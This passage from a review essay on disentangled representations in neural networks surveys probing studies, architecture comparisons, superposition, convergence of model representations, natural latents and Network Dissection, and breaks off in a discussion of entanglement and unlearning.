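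*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the same gap in causal terms, saying that two representations can be equivalent on the observed data and still differ under intervention. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise separates the claim that a feature is linearly decodable from the claim that later computation uses it. The measurements on transformers show only that features are decodable. Weight sweeps do intervene on the computation, but they were done on networks whose training data never varied the features in question.

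## How much does architecture matter in large trained models?

Large models are expensive to train, so most studies compare models that already exist, which usually differ in training as well as design.

### Task and architecture in molecular models

In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) compared ten models that predict properties of molecules. Steier measured how much a linear probe can learn about a molecule's geometry (how its atoms are arranged) once its composition (which atoms it contains) has been removed.

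Let $X$ hold a model's activations for 2,000 small organic molecules, and let $Z$ hold six numbers for each molecule's composition (the fractions of five elements and the number of atoms). A linear regression predicts the activations from the composition, and subtracting the prediction leaves

$$X_{\text{geom}}=X-Z\hat\beta,\qquad \hat\beta=(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top X.$$

A linear probe then predicts a property from $X_{\text{geom}}$. The main property was the HOMO–LUMO gap, an energy difference between two electron orbitals that depends strongly on geometry. Composition alone explains 39% of its variance, so the probe's $R^2$ can be at most 0.61. As a check, Steier took pairs of molecules with the same formula and predicted which had the larger gap. Predictions from the part removed by the regression were at chance, while those from the remaining part were 66.5% to 94.6% correct, depending on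 the model.

In the table, an equivariant model's internal vectors rotate with the molecule, while an invariant model's activations stay the same.

| Model | Symmetry | Training task | Probe $R^2$ for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaiNN | Equivariant | Gap | 0.53 |
| ViSNet | Equivariant | Gap | 0.51 |
| MACE | Equivariant | Gap | 0.44 |
| MACE, varied data | Equivariant | Energy and forces | 0.36 |
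| ANI-2x, varied data | Invariant | Energy | 0.33 |
| PaiNN | Equivariant | Energy | 0.31 |
| SchNet | Invariant | Energy | 0.26 |
| DimeNet++ | Invariant | Energy | 0.24 |
| MACE, two runs | Equivariant | Energy | 0.08 and 0.10 |

Steier concludes that the training task matters most. Training on energy instead of the gap lowered the score by 0.22 for PaiNN and by at least 0.34 for MACE. Equivariance helped only with a suitable task, since energy-trained MACE scored below the simpler invariant models. Varied data partly made up for an unsuitable task. But the MACE model with varied data also had five times as many parameters and learned forces as well as energy, so the data may not explain all of its advantage.

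Whether task matters more than architecture depends on which architectures one compares. Steier estimates the effect of architecture from energy-trained PaiNN and SchNet, which differ by only 0.05. Energy-trained PaiNN and MACE differ by more than 0.2, about as much as the two versions of PaiNN differ from each other. However, energy-trained MACE may have learned a poor representation. Its complete activations predicted the gap with an $R^2$ of at most 0.34, worse than the six composition numbers alone.

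Probing for the gap in models trained to predict it is also somewhat circular, because a good predictor needs that information in an easily readable form near its output. On the other three properties Steier tested, energy-trained PaiNN scored higher than gap-trained PaiNN, though gap-trained MACE kept its advantage. The training task therefore affects which information is easy to read, but the gap task did not make geometry more accessible in general.

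Like other linear probes, this method does not test orthogonality. In the skewed code $(c,\ c+0.5p)$, subtracting everything that $c$ predicts leaves $(0,\ 0.5p)$, which still gives a perfect score for $p$.

Architecture had a clearer effect on where the information was stored. MACE keeps separate scalar and vector channels up to its last layer. In the version with varied data, the scalar channels predicted the gap better than the vector channels did ($R^2$ of 0.76 against 0.34). The vector channels were better at predicting the dipole moment, which is itself a vector (0.59 against 0.38). ViSNet also has scalar and vector channels, but its vector channels held almost no linearly readable information about the gap ($R^2$ of 0.02). Steier suggests that MACE's channels specialise because the model preserves each channel's symmetry type through to the output.

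Nonlinear probes are unreliable after this kind of subtraction. Boosted decision trees recovered average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.68 from activations that should no longer have contained it. Steier nevertheless argues that ANI-2x stores much of its geometry nonlinearly, because a small neural network predicted the gap from the model's remaining activations with an $R^2$ of 0.78. That score exceeds the limit of 0.61, so part of it must come from composition.

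### What generalising to new combinations requires

A model might also need a particular geometry to recognise familiar concepts in unfamiliar combinations, whatever its training task. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, study an encoder with fixed weights and a linear classifier for each concept. The classifiers train on a permitted subset of the combinations and have to meet three conditions:

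- **Divisibility:** every combination of concept values has a region of the representation space that the classifiers assign to it.
- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any permitted subset are correct on all combinations.
- **Stability:** retraining on another permitted subset leaves the classifiers' probabilities unchanged.

Suppose that there are $k$ binary concepts and that gradient descent trains the classifiers with the logistic loss. The permitted subsets contain either just over half of all combinations, or one combination and the $k$ others that differ from it in a single concept. The theorem states that the representation of a combination $c$ must then be a sum of one vector per concept,

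$$z_c=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_{i,c_i},\qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0})\perp(u_{j,1}-u_{j,0})\ \text{ for } i\neq j,$$

so changing one concept moves the representation at right angles to a change in any other.

The proof relies on gradient descent converging to the widest-margin boundary, as in Jiang and colleagues' analysis. Stability then forces every training point to lie on the margin, so changing one concept cannot affect the classifier for another. Each classifier's weights point along the step for its own concept, so that step must be perpendicular to the steps for the other concepts.

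A classifier trained on the skewed code $(c+p,\ p)$, where $c$ is 0 for blue and 1 for red and $p$ is 0 for left and 1 for right, can mislabel a combination missing from its training set. Without the blue disc on the right, the training points are $(0,0)$ for blue and $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$ for red. The widest-margin boundary is $z_1=0.5$, which puts the missing disc, at $(1,1)$, on the red side. With the orthogonal code $(c,\ p)$, the widest-margin boundary is correct whichever disc is missing. A linear regression fitted to the three skewed points would recover the missing disc's colour exactly, so the error comes from choosing the boundary with the widest margin.

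This is a stronger argument for orthogonality than linear decodability, and it applies to any encoder. It describes what an encoder must look like to generalise perfectly, but doesn't show that training produces such an encoder. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation, and real classifiers may meet it only approximately.

They then measured how closely existing vision models match this geometry, including CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from pictures with captions, and DINO, which learns from pictures alone. For each concept value, they averaged the representations of all pictures that share it, then tested how well sums of these averages reproduced the individual representations. They did this only in the directions the classifiers use, and rescaled those directions so that a few large ones could not dominate the result.

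The sums explained 40% to 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline, and every model scored above the baseline on each dataset. The average cosine similarity between steps for different concepts was about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. Training therefore made these steps more nearly orthogonal, but a sum of separate concepts still left much of the variance unexplained.

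Models with more additive representations also generalised better. Uselis and colleagues trained classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. Accuracy rose with the additivity score on all three datasets, and the correlation persisted with much smaller and larger training sets. The correlation doesn't prove that additivity causes better generalisation, because a model that barely represents a concept would probably do badly on both measures. The models also differ in size, data and objective, so the results are only weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

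### Transformers and convolutional networks

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports that training had a larger effect on vision transformers than on a convolutional network. It uses a score called reverse predictivity, which measures how well the latent factors predict the activations, rather than how well the activations predict the factors. The score is low when most of a representation's activity reflects something other than the factors, even if a probe can read every factor. On a synthetic dataset, six trained vision transformers scored 0.145 to 0.235 higher than their untrained versions, while a convolutional ResNet-50 gained only 0.105. Even the best models reached only about a third of the maximum score.

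The transformers were trained with three different methods, and only one convolutional network was tested, so the difference in gains may not be due to architecture. On standard disentanglement datasets, how trained models compared with untrained ones also depended on the model, the dataset and how the factors were encoded.

*Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for transformers. Vision transformers outperformed ResNets in every spatial and temporal setting tested, and their representations better matched which objects tend to occur together. The paper suggests that attention can combine information from the whole image, while convolution works locally. But grouping a cup with a kettle is different from separating the cup's colour from its position, so this result doesn't show that transformers disentangle better.

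Better-matched comparisons have found smaller differences between architectures. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Conwell, Prince and colleagues that separated the effects of architecture, objective and training images. With matched training, convolutional networks and vision transformers predicted activity in the human visual system about equally well, and the objective and images mattered more than the architecture. Similarly, Pajot and colleagues found that the apparent advantage of transformers in shape perception largely disappeared in a fairer comparison. However, similarity to the brain does not measure disentanglement either.

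No one appears to have trained convolutional networks and transformers on the same images with the same objective and then compared the angles between their factor directions. Suitable models already exist, though. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) compared measures of similarity between networks using 35 vision models trained on the same image collection, including supervised and self-supervised versions of both architectures. Researchers could apply the tests of Uselis and colleagues to these models.

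### Transformers and recurrent language models

The closest thing to a matched comparison of language models is between Pythia, a transformer, and Mamba, a state-space model. Like a recurrent network, a state-space model compresses earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a 160-million-parameter Pythia with a 130-million-parameter Mamba that had the same tokenizer and training text. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on every layer of each model. For each Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens.

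| What Wang and colleagues compared with Pythia | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained from another random seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia model with newly trained sparse autoencoders | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture lowered the correlation by only 0.02 more than changing the random seed did. The matched features also appeared at similar relative depths. An experiment with RWKV, a recurrent language model, supported the conclusion. But single neurons in Pythia and Mamba showed almost no similarity.

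The averages may understate the effect of architecture. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each Pythia feature had twice as many possible matches as in the comparison between seeds. Many of the closest matches were simple features that respond to individual tokens, which any model of the same text needs. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Even an exact match wouldn't show that either model represents separate factors along orthogonal directions, because the correlations depend on when features are active, not on the angles between them.

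A later paper by Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, reaches a stronger conclusion, but its evidence is weaker. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a feature in a smaller Pythia model. They measured the overlap between two features by dividing the number of tokens that activate both by the number that activate at least one. They counted a feature as aligned if its best overlap exceeded 0.35, a threshold they chose after seeing the range of scores. No overlap was higher than 0.41.

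Two unrelated features that are each active on about 52% of tokens would reach an overlap of 0.35 by chance alone, so the result needs a baseline from random pairs, which Nagaraj and colleagues leave to future work. Pythia's dictionary was also more than twice as large as Mamba's, which made good matches easier to find. This difference weakens their suggestion that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated formatting features, since a small dictionary could cause the same mixing.

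Another method is to train one sparse dictionary, called a crosscoder, on two models at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) used it to compare an ordinary transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the feedforward blocks. The dictionary explained about 87% of the variance and contained fewer features specific to the mixture-of-experts model than to the ordinary one. But according to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), standard crosscoders favour shared features because these reduce the error for both models. They may therefore miss some differences between the models.

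These studies suggest that the text determines much of what a language model represents. They leave open whether architecture affects how disentangled those representations are. There appears to be no large-scale equivalent of Vafidis and colleagues' comparison of transformers and recurrent networks.

### Concepts that a prompt leaves unstated

Language models can separate a hidden concept from the form of the answer while they process a prompt. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested this in Gemma-2-27B with lists such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the right continuation is Ottawa. The model has to infer that each city is followed by its country's capital, although the prompt never names the country.

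To find where the model represents the country, the researchers copied the output of individual attention heads from one prompt into another. The first prompt might ask for the calling code of a Swiss university's country, and the second for the capital of a British city's country. If a head represents only the country, copying its output from the first prompt into the second should make the model answer Bern, the capital of Switzerland, and not the Swiss calling code.

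For one pair of heads, copying from prompts about universities and calling codes into prompts about cities and capitals moved the expected capital into the model's top ten answers in at least 73% of cases and made it the top answer in more than 40%. Without the intervention, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. Other heads, mostly in later layers, represented whether the answer should be a capital or a calling code.

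The effect grew with the number of examples in the prompt. With only two examples, the heads already produced noticeably different outputs for different countries, but copying these outputs had little influence on the answer. So the model could separate the countries before it made much use of that separation. Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from the same family, had a weaker, noisier version of the mechanism and was less accurate, so separation can vary considerably within one architecture.

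The same study trained two-layer transformers on tasks with one or more hidden numbers. In one task, the prompt gave pairs such as 5 and 9 or 3 and 7, and the model had to infer the constant offset, in this case four. The average activations for different offsets lay almost exactly on a line, and moving the activations along this line made the model add intermediate amounts. When the hidden number was the radius of a circle, the averages lay close to a plane. These two tasks cannot test whether a model separates several hidden numbers, because each has only one. A task with rectangles had two hidden side lengths and produced a two-dimensional surface, which is compatible with either orthogonal or skewed directions for the two lengths.

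All the models in this study are transformers. The results show that transformers can separate latent concepts in context, but not that they do so more readily than other architectures.

### A language model with built-in concepts

Researchers can design a model to contain disentangled concepts instead of looking for them after training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. They rejected the usual autoregressive design for two main reasons. An autoregressive model produces one token at a time, but a concept often spans several. Such a model also has no trained way to represent missing information, so it is hard to measure a word's influence by removing it.

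Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model trained to fill in masked tokens. Because masks are common in its training, replacing a word with a mask removes the word but leaves an input similar to those the model was trained on. The model generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Within a block, tokens can attend to one another in both directions and the model can fill them in any order, but tokens cannot attend to later blocks.

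Before the final linear map, a concept module divides the hidden vector $h$ into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon.$$

The vector $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of directions for more than 33,000 named concepts, which an automatic system labelled in the training text. The vector $\hat u$ is a similar sum over about three times as many unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Since the final map is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. One term in the training loss penalises dependence between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ to keep the unnamed part from duplicating the named one.

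The finished model averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for LLaMA 2 7B, 60.0 for LLaMA 3 8B, and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. Those three models used at least twice as much computing power in training, so the differences in score cannot be attributed to interpretability alone. In experiments with smaller models, Madsen and colleagues added the concept module to both autoregressive and diffusion models and found only a small change in how performance scaled with computing power.

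The concept module accounted for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to token scores. This includes the unnamed concepts, so it does not mean that people can understand 88% of a prediction. Steering the model by adding a concept's direction made the generated text express the concept more strongly, with an average score of 1.25 out of 2, but the text's quality averaged only 1.06 out of 2.

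The experiments do not show that diffusion made the concepts easier to separate. Madsen and colleagues found that all four of their interpretability measures improved with scale in the autoregressive models too. When they extrapolated the results to the size of Steerling-8B, they predicted that the autoregressive design would match or outperform diffusion on every measure. For example, its predicted score for how well concept directions matched their labels was 4.20 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for diffusion. The fitted curves left much of the variation unexplained, so this isn't good evidence that the autoregressive design is better, but it doesn't support choosing diffusion on these measures either.

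The claim that representations become more disentangled with scale also rests on a narrow test. The independence measure compares the named part as a whole with the unnamed part, so two named concepts could still have overlapping directions. It also uses covariance rather than correlation, so smaller activations can lower it even if separation doesn't improve.

The training schedule affected how separate the named and unnamed parts stayed, even though they were built into the architecture as separate parts. The dependence between them rose sharply during the last third of the main training run. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to masking too many tokens while replacing the correct concept labels with the model's own predictions. A further training stage with less masking and a revised independence penalty reduced the dependence by 19%.

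## Does disentanglement explain why networks learn concepts that people recognise?

Steerling-8B contains concepts with familiar names because its designers built them in. Researchers also find recognisable concepts in networks that nobody designed to contain them. For example, one network that learned only to name places had a unit that responded to table lamps. Disentanglement could explain this if networks separate the factors behind their data, and if people's concepts are factors of the same kind.

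### The argument

In full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A network that is competent at enough tasks recovers the latent factors behind its data and represents them separately.
2. The concepts that people use are such factors.
3. Competent networks therefore arrive at human concepts.

Vafidis and colleagues suggest that their multi-task theorem helps to explain why networks learn interpretable concepts. Because the theorem assumes only competence, they expect it to cover networks that become competent through self-supervised training too. But the theorem does not establish whether people's concepts are latent factors, and the factors in the experiments are coordinates that the researchers chose.

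In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) reasoned in the opposite direction, taking recognisable units as a hint that networks disentangle spontaneously. They also held that disentanglement rests on people's sense of what it means to mix up concepts. Under that definition, using disentanglement to explain why networks learn recognisable concepts would be circular, because people's judgements would already decide which representations count as disentangled. The explanation needs a definition that doesn't refer to people, such as the three grades.

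According to *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), most recent methods for aligning representations or extracting concepts assume that learning a representation inverts the process that generated the data. This assumption often goes unstated, and the identifiability theorems prove it only under strict conditions.

### Do models converge?

If competent networks all recover the same factors, their representations should resemble one another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained with different data, objectives and even input types are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Its main reason, which resembles the multi-task argument, is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. It adds that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation,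 and that a bias towards simple solutions should lead them to it.

Huh and colleagues measured how similar two networks were by finding each input's nearest neighbours in both and calculating how many were the same. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more similar to one another. Better language models were also more similar to vision models when the researchers compared captions with the matching pictures. However, the similarity between language and vision models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

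Later studies reached different conclusions about what converges. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some similarity measures rise with network size even for unrelated representations. Global measures, which use all the distances or inner products, have a chance level that grows with the width of the network. But with $k$ neighbours and $n$ inputs, chance neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$, or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs. Searching many pairs of layers for the best match also raises the score. After they corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs of inputs, the rise with network size largely disappeared from the global measures but remained in neighbour overlap.

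*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison changed both the scale and whether distances had to agree at once. For each model, the paper joined all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects every point, and then compared which links two models shared. This global measure also rose with model capability, but the trend flattened as the paper required closer agreement on link lengths.

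*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), the newest reply, weakens both conclusions. In the vision and language models studied, about 88% of the shared tree links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeated the local measure. The correction for layer search can also remove a real global trend. In one family of language models, it turned a rising trend into a falling one, while a comparison at a fixed layer still showed a rise. Global convergence is therefore still an open question.

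Two networks' representations could converge completely without being disentangled. If both networks encoded the disc's colour $c$ and position $p$ as $(cp,p)$, their representations would match perfectly even though the first coordinate mixes the two factors. This code arranges the discs differently from $(c,p)$, but comparing the two networks would not reveal the mixing. These measures also cannot detect whether the factors align with the axes, because rotating a representation leaves all distances unchanged.

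Low agreement is also hard to interpret. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, argue that two networks can contain the same features but look different because their neurons combine those features differently. Replacing the neurons with sparse autoencoder codes typically raised alignment scores in their toy models, with similar increases in vision networks.

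There are also philosophical objections. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the convergence hypothesis never makes clear what the models converge to, since a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that agreement between models does not settle what their representations are about, and suggests looking at what tasks a system uses them for.

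### Concepts that the data determine

Some researchers try to show that the data themselves single out certain concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from the problem, associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, that two models can make the same predictions with entirely different internal variables. They ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of whatever latent variables another agent uses.

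Suppose that both agents agree on the distribution of two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each agent's latent variables account for all the dependence between them. The guarantee then holds exactly when the first agent's variable $\Lambda$ meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once $\Lambda$ is known.
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$.

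For example, suppose the observations are two small patches from inside the disc. Each patch reveals the disc's colour and otherwise contains only noise that is independent between patches. The colour is then a natural latent, but the disc's position is not, because neither patch reveals it.

If $\Lambda$ can be determined from either observation alone, it is information that the two observations share. The other agent's latent variables must capture everything the observations share, so those variables determine $\Lambda$. Conversely, the other agent could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its latent variable, so the guarantee holds only if each of them determines $\Lambda$.

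Natural latents do not always exist. In two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin, the coin's bias explains everything the batches share, but neither batch determines it exactly. The median flip is usually the same in both batches, but it leaves some of their dependence unexplained. Wentworth and Lorell show that the theorem tolerates small errors, so it applies more widely.

This theorem concerns the information in a representation, not its geometry. The code $(cp,p)$ still determines the colour, even though no linear map can read the colour out. So if natural latents explain why people and networks share concepts, the explanation doesn't require disentanglement.

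Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with many concepts at once. *Condensation and relevance* contrasts condensation with ordinary compression, which mixes information together. Condensation is more like disentanglement because it sorts the information into pieces so that answering a typical question requires only a few of them.

*A summary of condensation* illustrates the theory with 36 points in four clusters, which all have the same shape and form two groups. A good model has one latent variable for each cluster's centre, one for each group's centre and one for the shape. A model's score on a subset of the points depends on the sum of the entropies of all the variables that contribute to that subset, each conditional on the variables it depends on. The closer this sum is to the subset's own entropy, the better the score. A model that generates the points one after another, each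 from all the earlier ones, scores badly on most subsets because the sum also includes the entropies of irrelevant points.

If two models have perfect scores on every subset, each variable in one model is a function of the corresponding variable in the other and of the broader variables above it. A perfect score requires a single observation to determine every variable that contributes to it, a requirement much like the redundancy condition.

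*Research directions in condensation* describes cases where the variables in two good models match only loosely. One model of a random walk summarises the path by its value at the midpoint, then at the midpoints of the two halves, and so on. Another good model could use slightly different cut points, and each variable in one would then correspond to a small set of variables in the other. According to the post, the colours at different points of a visual scene also probably do not allow the strict form of condensation that would give a one-to-one match. The theory therefore does not yet show that image data determine a unique set of concepts.

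### More features than dimensions

The claim that networks represent factors separately is harder to support when there are more factors than dimensions. Vafidis and colleagues use a linear readout, which cannot produce optimal outputs if the hidden layer has fewer dimensions than the tasks have factors, so their theorem does not apply in that case. Their networks had more than enough dimensions for the few factors involved, but a language model may need to track far more features than its residual stream has dimensions.

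Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

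Each active feature has a value of 1, and neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so reading one feature also picks up 0.31, the cosine of that angle, from each active neighbour. Subtracting 0.31 from every readout and applying a ReLU removes this interference when only one feature is active, as the table shows.

| Active features | Readouts of features 1 to 5 | After subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU |
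|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, the network misses both active features and detects feature 2, which is absent. Such errors matter less when features are rarely active together. If each of the five features is independently active on 10% of inputs, two or more are active together on about 8% of inputs. If each is active on 1%, this falls to about 0.1%.

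The pentagon does not reach any of the three grades of disentanglement. Each neuron carries several features, at most two of the five directions could have been perpendicular, and a linear probe recovers each feature with an $R^2$ of only 0.4 if the features are independent and equally variable. Every feature could still be something that people recognise, such as the presence of a dog or a car, so recognisable features don't have to be disentangled.

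The interference can be much weaker in large networks, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions $n$, although only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular. A defender of the argument could call a code that uses almost perpendicular directions approximately disentangled. But if the network uses this code because features are sparse and outnumber the dimensions, competence at many tasks is not enough to explain it.

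Some recognisable concepts also need more than one dimension, so the same activations can count as entangled or disentangled depending on which concepts the researcher starts with. The seven days of the week, for instance, could lie on a circle in a plane. A researcher who treats each day as a separate feature will find that neighbouring days have directions only 51 degrees apart and conclude that the network entangles them. If the researcher instead treats the day of the week as a single circular factor, its plane may be perpendicular to everything else, which would make the factor disentangled.

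### Which factors count as human concepts?

The premise that people's concepts are latent factors has a similar weakness, because several different sets of factors can usually describe the same data. For example, a colour can be split into red, green and blue, or into hue, saturation and brightness. Both descriptions are complete, and people use both. A network that separated red, green and blue would still not separate hue from brightness. Statistical independence might favour one description in a given dataset, but not necessarily the one that people find natural.

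Psychologists faced this problem earlier with factor analysis, which explains the correlations between test scores with a few hidden variables, such as verbal ability. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt, who in 1984 criticised investigators for naming factors and then implying that the factors have a reality beyond the measured variables. The same caution applies to a direction in a network that happens to have a convenient name.

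Liu, Gong and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found that named human concepts only partly match single features of language models, though some of the mismatch may come from the autoencoders. Wentworth and Lorell cite the overlap between human and machine concepts as motivation for their theory, but they do not measure that overlap.

### Rotating the units away

Network Dissection offers more direct evidence about what people recognise. Bau and colleagues compared the activity of each unit in convolutional networks with pictures in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. They selected the places where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5% and measured their overlap with the area of each labelled concept. A unit counted as a detector for that concept if the shared area was more than 4% of the combined area.

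To help check the labels, human raters looked at the 15 image patches that activated a unit most strongly and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, 194 of 256 units had a recognisable meaning. For those units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the descriptions that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels. The raters did not compare networks with different degrees of disentanglement.

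The researchers then applied a random rotation to the activations of the last convolutional layer, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A smaller rotation caused a smaller loss. The rotation did not change the network's accuracy, because the next layer can undo it. The longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant loss of detected concepts in networks trained on a different set of places and on objects.

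As the work on activation functions would lead one to expect, training had therefore aligned concepts with particular axes, making individual units more recognisable than arbitrary directions in the space. Rotation preserves linear decodability and orthogonality, so the experiment removed only axis alignment. The multi-task theorem does not favour any axes, so it cannot explain why recognisable units disappeared after the rotation. It could at most explain why a linear probe finds a concept somewhere in the activations.

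### Recognisable features in random networks

A sparse autoencoder looks for features along any direction, so a rotation would not stop it from finding them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) to test whether the features show what a network has learned.

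The study used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had their original weights from before training, while others had new random weights with the same average size and spread as the trained ones. As a control, the researchers replaced a trained model's token embeddings with random vectors, drawing a new vector each time a token occurred. They then had a language model describe what activated each feature and tested whether the description could be used to identify other examples that activated it.

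In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap was wider in small models. Earlier work with one-layer transformers and chess models had also found clear differences between trained and random networks.

Heap and colleagues suggest that text has a sparse structure, since most words and topics are absent from most passages, and that a network with random weights largely preserves this structure. An autoencoder could then find recognisable features that come from the text, not from the network's training. The fact that a description fits a feature is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned to separate factors.

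The trained and random networks did differ on another measurement, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, whereas in random models they remained specific to one or a few. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, but a network can have one without having learned anything about the world. The claim that training produces human concepts depends on the more abstract features, which the usual scores don't identify.

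### Labels, word statistics and selection

Networks might also learn human concepts because people put those concepts into the data. Image labels name human categories, and text consists of words that people chose. Huh and colleagues found that the representations in CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures with captions, were more similar to those in language models than other vision models' representations were. This similarity fell after further training on object categories. Training on captions therefore seems to make a vision model organise its representations more as language does.

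But explicit labels cannot be the whole explanation. The network with a unit for table lamps was trained on the names of places, without the label "lamp". Bau and colleagues also mention a self-supervised network, trained to generate videos, that had units for people. Human categories could still have an indirect influence. People distinguish bedrooms from kitchens partly by the objects in them, so detecting those objects can help a network name rooms.

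Word statistics offer a more specific explanation. Huh and colleagues consider networks that learn to tell which observations occur close together. Under idealised conditions, the inner product of two representations becomes

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)}+\text{constant},$$

where $P(a\mid b)$ is the probability of finding $a$ near $b$. In a study of colour, they found that language models placed colour words in roughly the arrangement in which people perceive colours. Statistics of which colours occur together in photographs gave a similar arrangement. The data on co-occurrence were thus enough to produce a humanlike geometry, although this was only one narrow domain.

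The formula also has a consequence for disentanglement that Huh and colleagues do not draw. Suppose that colours and positions occur together independently, so that how often two discs appear close together is a product of one term for their colours and one for their positions. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

$$f(c,p)\cdot f(c',p')=K_c(c,c')+K_p(p,p')+\text{constant}.$$

The step that changes only the colour, $f(c',p)-f(c,p)$, is orthogonal to the step that changes only the position, $f(c,p')-f(c,p)$, because the terms of their inner product cancel. Each term is itself an inner product between two values of $f$, and the result holds for any architecture that can represent these inner products.

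Disentanglement and recognisable concepts may have a common cause. Independent variation in the data could produce orthogonal factors in the network, and people might form their concepts from the same regularities. The two would then be correlated, but making a network more disentangled would not necessarily make its concepts easier for people to recognise.

Researchers' choices can also make the match look closer than it is. Like probes, Network Dissection can find only concepts that someone has labelled. Elhage and colleagues avoid defining features as things that people understand, since a network that predicts protein structures might discover something useful that nobody yet recognises. Huh and colleagues note that selection can begin earlier, since AI developers often aim for humanlike reasoning and may favour designs that produce it. These effects cannot create the lamp unit, but they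 make it hard to estimate what share of a network's features people would recognise.

### Entanglement and unlearning

Entanglement may have practical effects, whatever its relation to human concepts. Unlearning methods try to remove some of a trained model's knowledge without harming the rest, which should be harder when the knowledge to remove shares structure with the knowledge to keep. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) found that methods performed worse when the model's representations of the examples to forget and the examples to keep were more entangled. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image generators. Some methods that erased horses also degraded pictures of donkeys and zebras, and the damage to other concepts grew with their measured entanglement with the erased concept.

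These results come from comparing different data within a model, so properties of the data could explain them. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and unlearning methods the same and varied the model. They trained six transformers with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, of which roughly 3.7% was about biology.

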